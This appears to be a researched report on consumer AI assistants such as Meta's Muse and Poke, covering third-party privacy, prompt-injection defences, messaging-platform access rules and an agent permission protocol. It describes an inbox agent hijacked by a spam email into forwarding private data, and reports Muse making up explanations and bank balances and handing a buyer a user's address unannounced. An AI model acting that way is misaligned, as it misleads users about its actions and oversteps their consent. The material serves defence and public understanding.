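*When your AI reads someone else's messages too*, an opinion article by Esti Peshin in The Jerusalem Post, takes as its example a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple messages. Peshin imagines an executive asking an assistant to answer fifteen conversations, including ones with a lawyer, a friend and the children's school. The executive has given permission, but the other people haven't, and they have no way of knowing that the plugin exists.

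Peshin accepts that people have always been able to forward a letter or show a friend a text, but argues that an assistant with full access differs in scale. It can search the whole written history of a friendship whenever its owner asks a question, while a screenshot shares one message that somebody picked out.

OpenAI says its plugin reads messages only when a request requires it and doesn't build a permanent index of them. Vo's case shows that Instinct kept a searchable store of email, even after the user had withdrawn access. Peshin's objection therefore applies more strongly to Instinct than to the product that prompted it.

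Encryption doesn't keep messages from the assistant, because it reads them after the recipient's device has decrypted them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, made this point in 2025, in TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*. An agent that summarises someone's messages almost certainly sends them to a company's server for processing, so two people who choose Signal for its privacy can lose it when one of them connects an assistant.

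The trust network helps only when both people use Instinct and have decided what to share. For everybody else, the user decides. A friend who sends a WhatsApp message about a divorce can't opt out of training in the user's settings, and Google's protections don't apply to WhatsApp. The friend may live in a state with a right to deletion, but would first have to find out that Instinct has the message.

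## Muse: Meta's assistant and the problem of hostile instructions

Muse can access much of the same private material as Instinct. Meta has published a long description of what should happen if a hostile email or web page takes control of the assistant. Several of Meta's measures resemble Tab's promises. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by mid-November, so its record gives some idea of how well such measures work in ordinary use.

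### What Meta built

People text Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. They can name it, give it an avatar and choose how it writes. It keeps working after they close the app and messages them when something changes or it needs approval. It also makes unprompted suggestions. For example, Meta says Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Muse is free for most people, and Axios reported subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use. It has no ads, though Meta is looking at ways to earn money from what people buy through it. At launch, it was available only in the United States.

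Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Link directly, and Muse pays them with a payment method the user has saved. For purchases elsewhere, Link issues a single-use card number for the approved purchase. According to Stripe, the user approves the total in the chat each time and Muse never receives the underlying card details. Link also covers some purchases against loss, damage and price drops.

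Stripe supplies the same wallet to Instinct, so at least two of Tab's rivals keep card numbers away from the language model. Tab promises this too, but the feature no longer sets an assistant apart.

The design around the model is more unusual. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that Meta built the system to "assume the agent may be under attack". Each user gets a separate virtual machine, divided into two compartments. One holds the agent's harness, its files and the tools it runs, because those have to handle text from strangers. The other holds the user's passwords and the safety software. An attacker who used hostile text to take control of the first compartment would still have to break into the second to read a password. Muse can use a password without it entering the model's input, much as a payment tool can with a card number.

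Separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection. A program called Sentinel then checks anything Muse tries to send to the internet and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Muse also keeps a log of what it has done and plans to do.

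Meta promises less privacy than Tab does. It keeps conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems, but may use them to train its models unless the user opts out. Meta stores the user's data on a machine it runs. It planned to release a version of Muse by the end of 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds.

Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that in the final weeks before launch, engineers found several flaws in the barrier between each user's virtual machine and the rest of Meta's systems. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive Meta databases. Teams worked nights and weekends to fix the flaws. An anonymous source at Meta called some of the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Koebler points out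 that such a rush isn't unusual before a big launch, and Meta did find these flaws first. Several of them were in Linux software for running virtual machines, which many other companies use. A startup that gives its assistant a separate computer has to patch such flaws as fast as Meta did, or rent from a cloud company that will.

### The messages Muse seemed to have read

In September, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., was discussing the new iPhones with a podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, when Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. The notification also mentioned a message from Aten's editor about having a column ready for Monday. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Aten hadn't asked for any of this and remembered explicitly refusing Muse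 access to messages.

Muse then wrote that it had read Aten's notifications, an explanation that appears to have been made up. TechRadar called it a lie, but a more likely cause is that a language model asked about its past actions will write a plausible answer whether or not it has a record of them. The log that Meta promises its users should be better evidence of what Muse did than anything Muse writes about itself.

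Meta disputed Aten's account and maintained that Muse could not have read the messages unless Aten had allowed it. Manton Reece, who makes Mac software, tested this claim. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to an app that, like Muse, runs outside the restrictions Apple puts on most apps. The code tried to open the database where the Mac stores text messages, but the operating system blocked it because the user had not given the app a permission called Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to reach the database through another program that had the permission, and the Mac displayed a warning that Aten would surely have noticed.

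After testing, Reece was fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the message database without permission, but the tests covered only two routes, and there is at least one more. On a Mac, Muse asks for permission to record the screen and to use the accessibility features, which let one app read and operate others. An app with those permissions can read a conversation that is open on the screen without touching the database. Aten could have granted them for another purpose and still believed that Muse had no access to messages. This is a guess, but it would mean that Aten remembers the events correctly and that Meta is right about what it built. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) went further and accused Muse of stealing past and present messages and uploading them to Meta's cloud, but one notification about two conversations is weak evidence for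 that.

Meta's own staff later reported similar surprises. In November, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) described internal posts from employees who worried that Muse was mixing up different people's accounts. One employee got a reminder to answer a sister's message on Signal and didn't recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, which often show message text. Meta replied that Android users have to opt in to notification access, and that employees test different versions from the public one. The colleague's finding and Meta's reply may both be true if the default existed only in the staff version.

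Other messages were false. In the middle of a chat about tides and fishing weather, Muse told an employee the balances of two bank accounts, down to the cent. A member of Meta's AI team blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, and wrote that the inventions tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics". Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, reports that the out-of-context messages were invented in this way, not leaked. That is better than a leak, but the recipient can't tell which it is. Users also can't trust an assistant that makes up bank balances when it reports that it has paid a bill.

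### How a stranger's email can take over an assistant

None of these cases involved an attack on Muse, but an attacker could try to exploit the same access by sending an email.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), written almost a year before Muse came out, gives the example of an assistant that manages an inbox. A spam email contains an instruction to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the sender. The attack works only if the assistant can read text from strangers, access private data, and act or send information out.

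Removing any one of the three stops the attack. If the assistant opens only emails from close friends, it never reads the instruction. If it can't access private data, it has nothing private to forward. If a person checks each draft before it goes out, the data isn't sent. Meta's rule therefore allows an agent no more than two of the three in one session. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

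Ordinary errands tend to need all three. To return a jacket, the assistant has to read the shop's email, look up the order in the user's inbox and write back. Muse is built for such errands, so by Meta's own rule its safety depends on supervision. In 2025 Meta preferred to supervise agents with ordinary software and human approval, and described using one AI agent to oversee another as a research topic. Sentinel, which Meta calls an agent in its announcement, now supervises Muse. If a language model makes some of Sentinel's decisions, carefully written text might fool both Sentinel and Muse, and the protection would be weaker than a fixed rule that no wording can change. But a fixed rule can't be used to judge whether an email to a plumber makes sense.

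Tab's separate accounts limit the private data its assistant can reach. One of Meta's examples of a safe design is a research assistant with a browser that has no saved logins and little private information beyond the request itself. Tab describes its assistant's computer in similar terms. The assistant resembles Meta's example less once it also has a home address and a wallet, and no longer resembles it if the user connects an inbox.

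### How often attacks work

Meta trained Muse to recognise hostile instructions, as other companies do with their models. This helps, but Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers the model family behind Muse, still lists prompt injection by adaptive attackers as a weakness that many competing models share. These attackers keep changing the text until something works, so a model can do very well on a fixed list of known attacks and still fail against a patient person.

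For this reason developers add defences outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classifies defences in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) by whether they sit in the model, the guardrails around it, the harness or the tools. This placement can matter a great deal. In a Peking University test reported in *Where the check lives* (2026), 46 of 75 injected attacks got past a conventional list of forbidden actions, while only 3 of 75 got past a system that issued permissions outside the text the model reads.

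That is a fall from 61% to 4%, but the average time rose from 145 seconds to 316. These figures come from one set of attacks on one set-up, so they don't give a rate for Muse or Tab, but the reason for the difference should apply to both. A list of forbidden actions has to cover every trick, and it might ban gift cards but omit prepaid phone credit. A permission to spend up to $85 at one grocer rules out both, and Link's single-use cards work on much the same principle.

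Even a low success rate adds up over many attempts. If each hostile page independently has a 1% chance of misleading the assistant, the chance that 100 pages all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%. At 4% per page it is about 98%, and at 0.1% it is still almost 10%.

Most pages are harmless, so one household might take years to come across 100 hostile ones. But if a large company runs a million assistants and each reads one hostile page with a 1% success rate, about 10,000 of them would follow its instructions.

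Real attempts aren't independent either. The same text copied onto 100 pages will probably fail nearly everywhere or work nearly everywhere, so the copies are less dangerous than 100 independent attempts would be. Repeated attempts by an attacker who learns from each failure are more dangerous than independent ones.

In this calculation, an attack counts as successful if the model obeys the page, even if the user loses nothing. Any loss depends on what the assistant can do next. Meta offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, and up to $300,000 for the most serious flaws, such as an escape from the virtual machine. Meta clearly thinks successful attacks are possible, but the size of these rewards suggests it expects them to be rare.

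### What approval and hidden passwords can still prevent

If an assistant never receives a password, an attacker who hijacks it can't take the password and log in later from another computer. But the attacker can still use the account through the assistant while the attack lasts. If Muse has permission to read someone's mail, for example, hostile text may get it to search that mail.

The data then has to get out, and an approval step can stop it there, because Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. This works well if the question shows the exact recipient and text, since most people would notice that their tax return was about to go to a stranger. They couldn't notice this if Muse only asked whether to send the reply. Software outside the model should write the question, because a hijacked model could describe the email falsely. As with the grocery order, a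 question about a purchase should list the items as well as the total.

People also stop reading questions they see too often. An assistant that asks for approval 20 times a day asks more than 7,000 times a year, and nearly every time the right answer is yes. A hostile request would appear in the same format as the rest, perhaps when the user was distracted. Meta's executives told Axios they knew people might approve requests reflexively, and the company's 2025 rule lists a user blindly confirming a warning as one way a design that follows the rule can still fail.

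Muse therefore asks the user only about more sensitive actions and carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Users are then more likely to read the questions, but the approach depends heavily on how much they agreed to earlier.

Matt Robb used Muse to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, without Robb realising that someone was coming. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. If Robb had told Muse to sell the item, arranging a pickup at his house was arguably part of the job, but a person selling it for him would have told him about the pickup. An assistant should ask before giving a stranger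 the user's home address, whatever the user agreed to at the start.

Software companies face the same choice with agents for their own staff. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a Microsoft agent that helps run cloud services. Human review made the agent safer but less able to work alone, while logins that were always available made it more independent but less safe. Microsoft moved the control into the software around the model. For a household, a permission that covers one errand and then expires would do something similar, reducing the number of questions without leaving every account open.

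Better models won't necessarily make this easier. In October Meta described Muse Wonder, a newer family of agent models trained to try other approaches when something gets in the way. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta also designed the models to check with users before important actions and still recommends human confirmation before anything irreversible. Persistence helps when a booking page crashes, but a persistent model may also try to get around a permission the user has refused, which is another reason to have separate software enforce the refusal.

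### What Meta and Apple already own

Meta has 3.9 billion users (Krištopaitytė, 2026), an advantage that a startup can't rent the way it can rent a language model, a phone number or a wallet. Many of these people have spent years telling Meta who their friends are and what they like, and Muse connects to Instagram and Facebook. Tab's assistant starts with whatever the user types. In *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, Krištopaitytė worries that Muse's memory could also take in information about friends and relatives who never signed up for it, as Instinct's can.

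Meta also owns some of the services Muse uses. Muse can sell a chair on Facebook Marketplace and discuss the price with its user on WhatsApp, while Tab is on WhatsApp only under Meta's rules. Meta can afford to give most people the service free, and it trains its own models. It can also hire outside experts, as it did in June 2026 with three founders of Virtue AI, a startup that makes security tools for AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

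Muse's size doesn't guarantee it access to other companies' services. Amazon won't let it shop there, and JPMorgan Chase won't let agents into customers' accounts. Meta's reputation may be a bigger handicap. Reece notes that many people still believe, without evidence, that Instagram listens through their phone's microphone, and doubts that technical evidence will reassure people who remember Meta's earlier privacy violations. Some of them might prefer a company they have never heard of, which is probably Tab's best chance to compete with Muse.

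Apple has less of that problem, and it controls the phone. In June 2026 it announced a rebuilt version of its assistant Siri, made with Google and due that autumn. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* reports that the new Siri can find information in a person's texts, emails and photos, and that Apple is betting that people want to keep such data on their own devices. Apple's demonstrations showed Siri finding things more than doing errands. It found a podcast that someone had recommended in a message, and moved camping tips from an email to a packing list. Craig Federighi, a senior vice president, said it was "very early days" for agents that carry out long tasks.

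So Siri, as announced, wouldn't do much of what Tab offers. But the warnings Reece ran into on the Mac come from Apple, which decides which permissions a rival's assistant must request before it can read anything. Siri also comes with the phone, so someone who only wants to find that podcast again has no reason to give a startup access to their messages.

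## Poke: how an assistant gets into iMessage and WhatsApp

Apple and Meta each have their own assistant, and each decides which other assistants can reach people in its messaging app. The Interaction Company of California, the startup that makes the assistant Poke, spent a couple of months meeting Apple's conditions and complained to the European Commission about Meta.

Yopedia dates Poke's launch to September 2025, starting with an early-access phase in which a gatekeeper called the Bouncer screened new users. TechCrunch's *Apple approves Poke as the first AI agent* (2026) gives March 2026. March is probably when Poke opened to everyone, because Telecom Live's *WhatsApp changes its terms* had already listed it among the assistants that would lose access to WhatsApp in January 2026. Poke also worked over SMS and Telegram. People used it for planning, calendars, fitness tracking, smart-home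 controls and photo edits, and it had relayed about 100 million messages by June.

*Apple's Messages app on iPhone now has a third-party AI agent* (Christoffel, 4 June 2026) reported that Apple had approved Poke for iMessage, the first outside AI agent it had allowed there. *Poke Is the First AI Agent to Work Natively Inside Apple's iMessage* (Mohammed) reported that the release had problems at first but that the agent was soon working normally.

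Co-founder Marvin von Hagen said that being first had a lot to do with trust. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, then bought Poke within about eleven weeks, and Heath was reporting the recent sale by 21 August. AInauten's *Why Cognition bought Poke* put the price in the low nine figures and said that Cognition would bring Poke's conversational style to Devin.

### What Apple approved

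Poke got its approval through Messages for Business, a service Apple built years ago so that airlines, shops and hotels could talk to their customers in iMessage. The customer has to start the conversation, for example by tapping a button on the company's website, as ServiceNow's *Conversational Integration with Apple Messages for Business* explains. The Messages app opens and the customer writes the first text. Apple passes it to a messaging provider, a company that connects businesses to the service, and the provider delivers it to a bot or an employee.

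The customer sees the company's name and a verified logo instead of a phone number. Apple's servers briefly decrypt each message on this channel, although Twilio, one of the providers, advertises end-to-end encryption.

Until June, Apple hadn't let a stand-alone AI agent use the service. iGeeksBlog lists what Poke had to do to get in:

- prove that it could offer live support when a user needed it
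- identify the assistant clearly as AI
- submit testimony from its messaging providers
- follow Apple's design guidelines, including Apple-style buttons and link previews

The support rule makes sense for an airline, whose staff can rebook a passenger when the bot gets stuck. A personal assistant's conversations cover much more, so a person who steps in may see private messages that have nothing to do with the problem.

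The AI label is of little use to someone who has signed up for an AI assistant. It would be more useful to people the agent calls, such as a dentist's receptionist or a plumber, but Apple's rule covers only the conversation with the user.

Von Hagen, Poke's founder, expected anyone else to need a couple of months for the same process. He had some reason to make the approval sound hard to get, but a small company would need time to meet the conditions, especially if it had no support staff.

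Poke pays Apple a fee for each user. Von Hagen didn't share the amount, so outsiders can't work out what it costs to run an approved assistant on iMessage.

### Reaching iMessage without approval

Apple offers no public API for controlling an ordinary iMessage account with software. Developers work around this by signing a Mac in to an Apple account and running a program on it that reads incoming messages and controls the Messages app. Some OpenClaw users do this at home, while a startup can rent iMessage-compatible numbers from a supplier such as AgentPhone.

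The unapproved version can look better to the user than the approved one. The assistant appears as an ordinary contact with a phone number and can message the user first. The startup also doesn't need a support team or two months of negotiations.

Apple can shut it down without much warning. In December 2023 Apple blocked Beeper Mini, an app that let Android phones send iMessages, within days of its release. The cases aren't identical, because Beeper imitated Apple's software instead of using a real Mac for every message, but Apple clearly watches for traffic that doesn't come from people with Apple devices. A single account exchanging texts with thousands of strangers would be fairly easy to spot. Recipients can also report an unknown sender as junk.

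Losing an account is worse for a company than for a hobbyist, who can open another. The company loses its conversations with all the customers on that account, possibly while some of them are waiting to approve a payment. It would then have to contact them from an unfamiliar number and ask them to trust it, as a scammer would.

### WhatsApp's ban on general-purpose assistants

Companies connect their software to WhatsApp through Meta's WhatsApp Business Platform. They can write freely only within 24 hours of the user's last message. After that, they have to use template messages, which Meta approves in advance and charges for.

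This is awkward for an assistant whose errands take days. If a user asks on Monday for an earlier dentist's appointment and the practice calls on Thursday, the assistant has to either fit the news into a template or send a template asking the user to reply so that the conversation can continue.

On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms, effective from 15 January 2026, that barred "AI Providers" from the platform when AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality", as quoted by 9to5Mac. An airline could still use a language model to answer questions about baggage, but OpenAI couldn't offer ChatGPT there. Meta gave itself "sole discretion" to decide whether AI was a product's primary functionality.

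The change affected the 50 million people who used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, a figure Tech Policy Press attributes to OpenAI. OpenAI and Microsoft both said they would withdraw their chatbots from WhatsApp.

Meta said it had built the platform for companies to talk to their customers, not to distribute assistants, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*. Meta also argued that chatbots put extra strain on its systems. This is plausible, since people may text an assistant all day but an airline only a few times a year. But a traffic limit or a modest fee would have dealt with the strain, and Meta kept its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app.

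### The competition cases

Regulators in several countries objected, and Meta's position has since varied by country. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), last updated on 15 October, allows general-purpose assistants only where the law requires Meta to allow them. The user's phone number determines which country's rules apply.

In December 2025, Italy's competition authority told Meta to suspend the ban. Meta complied but set a price. Çelebi (2026) reported in *Italy becomes test case for Meta's third-party AI chatbot pricing model* that, from 16 February, Meta would charge an assistant's maker $0.0691 for each AI reply to an Italian user. In March, Meta extended paid access to the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe and Brazil* (2026)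 lists prices of €0.0490 to €0.1323 a message in Europe, depending on the country, and $0.0625 in Brazil.

Brazil's case began with complaints from two assistant makers, Luzia and Zapia. CADE, the Brazilian competition authority, suspended the new terms in January, and its tribunal unanimously upheld the order on 4 March. Meta had argued in the case that AI developers didn't depend on WhatsApp to compete. Poke's survival on SMS and Telegram partly supports this, but WhatsApp is a much larger part of daily life in Brazil than either. A federal court in Brasília also sided with CADE. In a passage CADE quotes, the judge found that a ban would give Meta AI an artificial monopoly inside WhatsApp.

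Meta began charging in Brazil a week after the tribunal's ruling. It argued that the order only stopped it from excluding chatbots and that its fee was commercially reasonable. In April, CADE rejected this argument and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta fully complied. The commissioner in charge of the case linked it to constructive refusal to deal, in which a company sets terms so costly that they effectively turn a rival away. Meta's October page still lists charges for Brazilian users. It's unclear whether Meta is paying the fine or has won a later ruling.

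The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its investigation in December 2025 after complaints from Poke's maker, from the French startup Agentik and from a Spanish rival, according to GDN Online. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reported that Meta offered paid access in March and a free month in May. Neither offer settled the matter. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was so high that access remained blocked in practice.

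On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) describes the order as protection against damage to the market during the investigation, not as a final decision that Meta broke the law. The order lasts until that decision or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, it could be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties. Brazil's fine is far smaller, at 250,000 reais a day, or about 91 million a year. That difference may be why access is free in Europe but not in Brazil.

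Two days after the order, Ferrari and Crofts (2026) reported in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* that Poke was returning. Its maker was open to "reasonable" charges but preferred them to be per user rather than per message.

Meta said it would appeal. In a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), it called the order "regulatory overreach" that gave OpenAI and other very large companies a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. For replies, this argument was weak in June, because Meta hadn't charged ordinary businesses for them since November 2024. It became stronger on 1 October, when Meta began charging businesses for replies beyond a monthly free allowance, while the order still let OpenAI reply to millions of people for free.

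The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals could do without WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

Turkey went further on price than Brazil had at first. The Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026) required conditions that wouldn't hinder other assistants practically or economically, which left Meta less room to replace a ban with a fee. Since 15 October, assistants have been able to reply to Turkish users without a fee.

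The United States isn't on Meta's list, so under Meta's rules a company can't use the business platform to offer a general-purpose assistant to someone with an American number.

### What the fees do to the cost of a heavy user

Meta charges for messages the assistant sends, not for those the user sends. The table compares a light user who gets three replies a day with a heavy user who gets 30, over a 30-day month. It leaves out free allowances and the cost of the AI.

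| Rate | Per reply | Light user, 90 replies | Heavy user, 900 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, ordinary business | $0.0068 | $0.61 | $6.12 |
| Brazil, AI provider | $0.0625 | $5.63 | $56.25 |
| Italy, AI provider, February to May 2026 | $0.0691 | $6.22 | $62.19 |
| Cheapest European country, AI provider, March to May 2026 | €0.0490 | €4.41 | €44.10 |
| Dearest European country, AI provider, March to May 2026 | €0.1323 | €11.91 | €119.07 |

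In Brazil, an assistant's maker pays about nine times as much as an ordinary business to deliver the same message. Extra traffic can't easily explain the difference, because a company that sends more messages already pays more in total.

Muse's cheaper subscription costs $20 a month. At the Brazilian AI rate, delivery charges alone would use up that amount after 320 replies, or fewer than 11 a day. A free assistant would lose money on every reply. Blockport's *Meta to open WhatsApp Business API to rival AI chatbots in Brazil* reports that some developers who had left WhatsApp hesitated to return because of the fees.

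The maker also pays for the language model. Meta (2026) estimates that a business using another company's AI pays about 2 cents for a simple reply and 9 cents for a more complex one. These estimates are part of Meta's pitch for its own business agent, so they may not be neutral. On those figures, the Brazilian fee would raise the cost of a simple reply to 8.25 cents and of a complex one to 15.25 cents.

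A price per message also affects how an assistant writes. Three short texts cost three times as much as one long text with the same content, so the fee makes it more expensive for an assistant to chat the way friends do, which was Poke's main attraction. The fee also gives the maker a reason to leave out progress reports. A grocery order might need six messages: a confirmation, a question about the granola, the basket for approval, a receipt, a notice of a substitution and a delivery time. Together they would cost 37.5 cents in Brazil. The substitution notice is the easiest to cut, even though a person with a nut allergy needs it more than any of the others.

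With a price per user, an assistant can send any number of updates for the same fee. Apple's real fee is secret, but if it were $1 a month, the heavy user's replies would cost about a tenth of a cent each. This pricing would be hardest on services with many users who rarely write. A free assistant with a million such users would owe Apple $1 million a month, unless Apple counted only active users.

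Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) also gives ordinary businesses 1,000 free replies a month for each phone number. That allowance is negligible when thousands of users share a number. If Meta let AI companies have the allowance and each user's assistant had its own number, all 900 of the heavy user's replies would be free.

### How Tab might connect

It isn't clear which route Tab uses on either app. Tab had time to get Apple's approval for iMessage, because it launched four months after Poke was approved and von Hagen estimated that the process takes a couple of months. If approved, Tab would have to pay Apple for each user and keep people available for support.

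Tab promises an assistant with its own phone number. That fits an ordinary iMessage account at least as well as a Messages for Business account, which shows a company name instead of a number. But the assistant may use the number only to call shops and restaurants. If Tab does rely on ordinary accounts, Apple could cut off its iMessage users at any time by enforcing its rules.

WhatsApp is the harder case, since Tab is an American startup and the United States isn't on Meta's list of countries. Tab may have a private agreement with Meta, or offer WhatsApp only to users with numbers from listed countries. It could also argue that it sells errands and that AI is incidental, as it is for a travel agent, but Meta, which runs a competing assistant, would judge that argument. Tab may instead automate ordinary WhatsApp accounts, as OpenClaw's owners do, but WhatsApp's consumer terms forbid non-personal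 use without permission, and Meta can ban the accounts.

The European order would help Tab if it expanded to Europe. Ribera pointed out that half the complainants were American companies and that non-European firms could use the free access too. That access may end as soon as the investigation does, so it would be a poor basis for a long-term business.

Tab could fall back on SMS, which Apple and Meta don't control. American phone carriers charge for business texts and vet the companies that send them, and SMS has no end-to-end encryption. Still, an assistant that lost access to a messaging app but kept its phone number could continue an errand over SMS, as long as the user noticed the new thread and believed it was the same assistant.

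## Personal Agent Protocol: whether shops and services let assistants in

Besides reaching its user, an assistant needs access to shops' websites. When an automated browser visits a grocer's website from a data centre, the grocer can't tell whether it belongs to a customer's assistant, a competitor copying prices or a thief testing stolen card numbers. Shops have spent years on software that blocks such visitors, and a CAPTCHA that stops a thief may well block a customer's assistant too.

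Some assistants get round this by signing in with the customer's own password, which makes them look like the customer. Neither the shop nor the customer can then limit what the assistant does. The website of Personal Agent Protocol, a new open standard, calls this "all or nothing" and predicts that companies and agents will waste more and more effort on detection and disguise.

Sierra and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, on 6 October 2026, the day before Tab's launch. Sierra, where Instinct's founder used to work, makes AI agents that handle customer service for businesses. Under the protocol, a business publishes what agents may do, and each customer decides how much of that to allow. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest has signed in, and take a booking only with the guest's approval.

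### Returning a jacket

If a user asks an assistant to return a jacket, the assistant first fetches a small file, poppy.json, from a fixed address on the shop's website. The file identifies the shop and lists its sign-in service, the permissions an agent can request and the ways an agent can work with the shop. The assistant also checks that the sign-in service lists this shop as one it serves, so an unrelated website can't use the shop's login page.

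The assistant starts as a guest, which is enough to ask about the returns policy or check whether a jacket is in stock. It needs access to the customer's account to look up an order. The user signs in on the shop's own page through OAuth, so the assistant never gets the password. Shops can also let an agent sign in with the customer's email address and password, which is more convenient but gives the agent the password.

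The user then chooses the assistant's access. In the October draft, the options were read-only and write, so an assistant with read-only access could find the jacket order but not return it. Version 1.0, published in November, allows more specific permissions. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (박, 2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, reproduces an example from the specification with separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and changing saved addresses. The example also marks changes to orders as irreversible. The user could let the assistant return the jacket without letting it alter the delivery address, which is one of the first things a thief would change.

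The shop sees a single session even if the assistant asks about returns as a guest, signs in and then moves to a web page. A short-lived digital token identifies the session. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for programmers that attaches a fresh proof to each request, so a thief who copied the token couldn't use it without the agent's secret key. The same software gives each company a different identifier for the user, which makes it harder for two shops to compare records, although they could still match a name and delivery address.

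The shop decides whether the assistant browses its website, uses a programming interface (a way for one program to request data or actions from another), or talks to the shop's own agent. A programming interface is usually fastest, because the assistant receives the order as plain data instead of finding it on a page. Talking to an agent suits questions with no fixed form, such as whether the shop has anything warmer. Sierra sells these agents to companies, so it gains if many shops choose to have one.

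None of this prevents prompt injection, because the assistant still reads text from the shop, from outside sellers and perhaps from the shop's agent. Narrow permissions limit what a misled assistant can do.

The protocol could give Tab one less reason to connect to a user's inbox. An assistant with permission to see orders can look up the jacket's order number at the shop instead of in the user's email. But the shop then learns which customer the assistant works for, so the user loses some of the privacy of shopping through the assistant's own account. I think most people would accept this when returning the jacket, since the shop already knows who bought it.

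### From the first draft to version 1.0

Sierra published draft 0.1 of the specification on 9 October, three days after the announcement. *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026) reports that the protocol went through four drafts in a month. Sierra announced version 1.0 on 13 November.

PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) names six companies working with Sierra and Meta at the start: Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Genesys makes customer-service software and Rocket arranges mortgages. Meta's list also included NiCE, another customer-service company. On 9 October Sierra added 35 design partners, including OpenAI, Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare, and 60 more joined with version 1.0. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker of the standard, noted in October that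 Anthropic, Google and Amazon were missing.

Tab wasn't among the launch partners, and it's unclear whether it has joined since. The specification is public under a licence that lets anyone use it for free, so Tab could support the protocol without becoming a partner. Being listed as a partner also doesn't show that a company has done more than lend its logo.

Use of the protocol varied a lot in November. Shopify, whose software runs online shops in more than 175 countries, automatically published the file for all its merchants, though many of them may not know they take part. Muse began looking for the file on every site it visited. Together, these give the protocol many shops and many assistants, which most new standards lack.

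박 checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November and found that all four still had version 0.4 files. The specification makes 0.4 and 1.0 incompatible, so an assistant that supported only 1.0 couldn't have used any of them. Four files are a small sample, and Shopify can presumably fix this centrally, but "every Shopify shop supports it" didn't mean that every shop supported the new version that week.

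Mercury's customers can have an agent check balances, sort spending and request transfers, which go out only after passing the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings and find upgrades for loyalty members, who approve each upgrade before paying. Finishing a purchase inside the conversation was still in development. *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026) reports that the lender Synchrony was testing how agents might help shoppers find products and arrange instalments.

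### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

A shop may know what a customer has allowed an assistant to do, but not whether the program contacting it is that assistant. Visa and Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, had published a standard for checking this a year earlier, called the Trusted Agent Protocol.

Under Visa's standard, an agent's maker registers with Visa and gets its approval. The agent then signs each request with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a public list. The signature covers the page's address and expires quickly, so nobody can copy it from one shop and use it at another. The request can also carry information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer and take payment.

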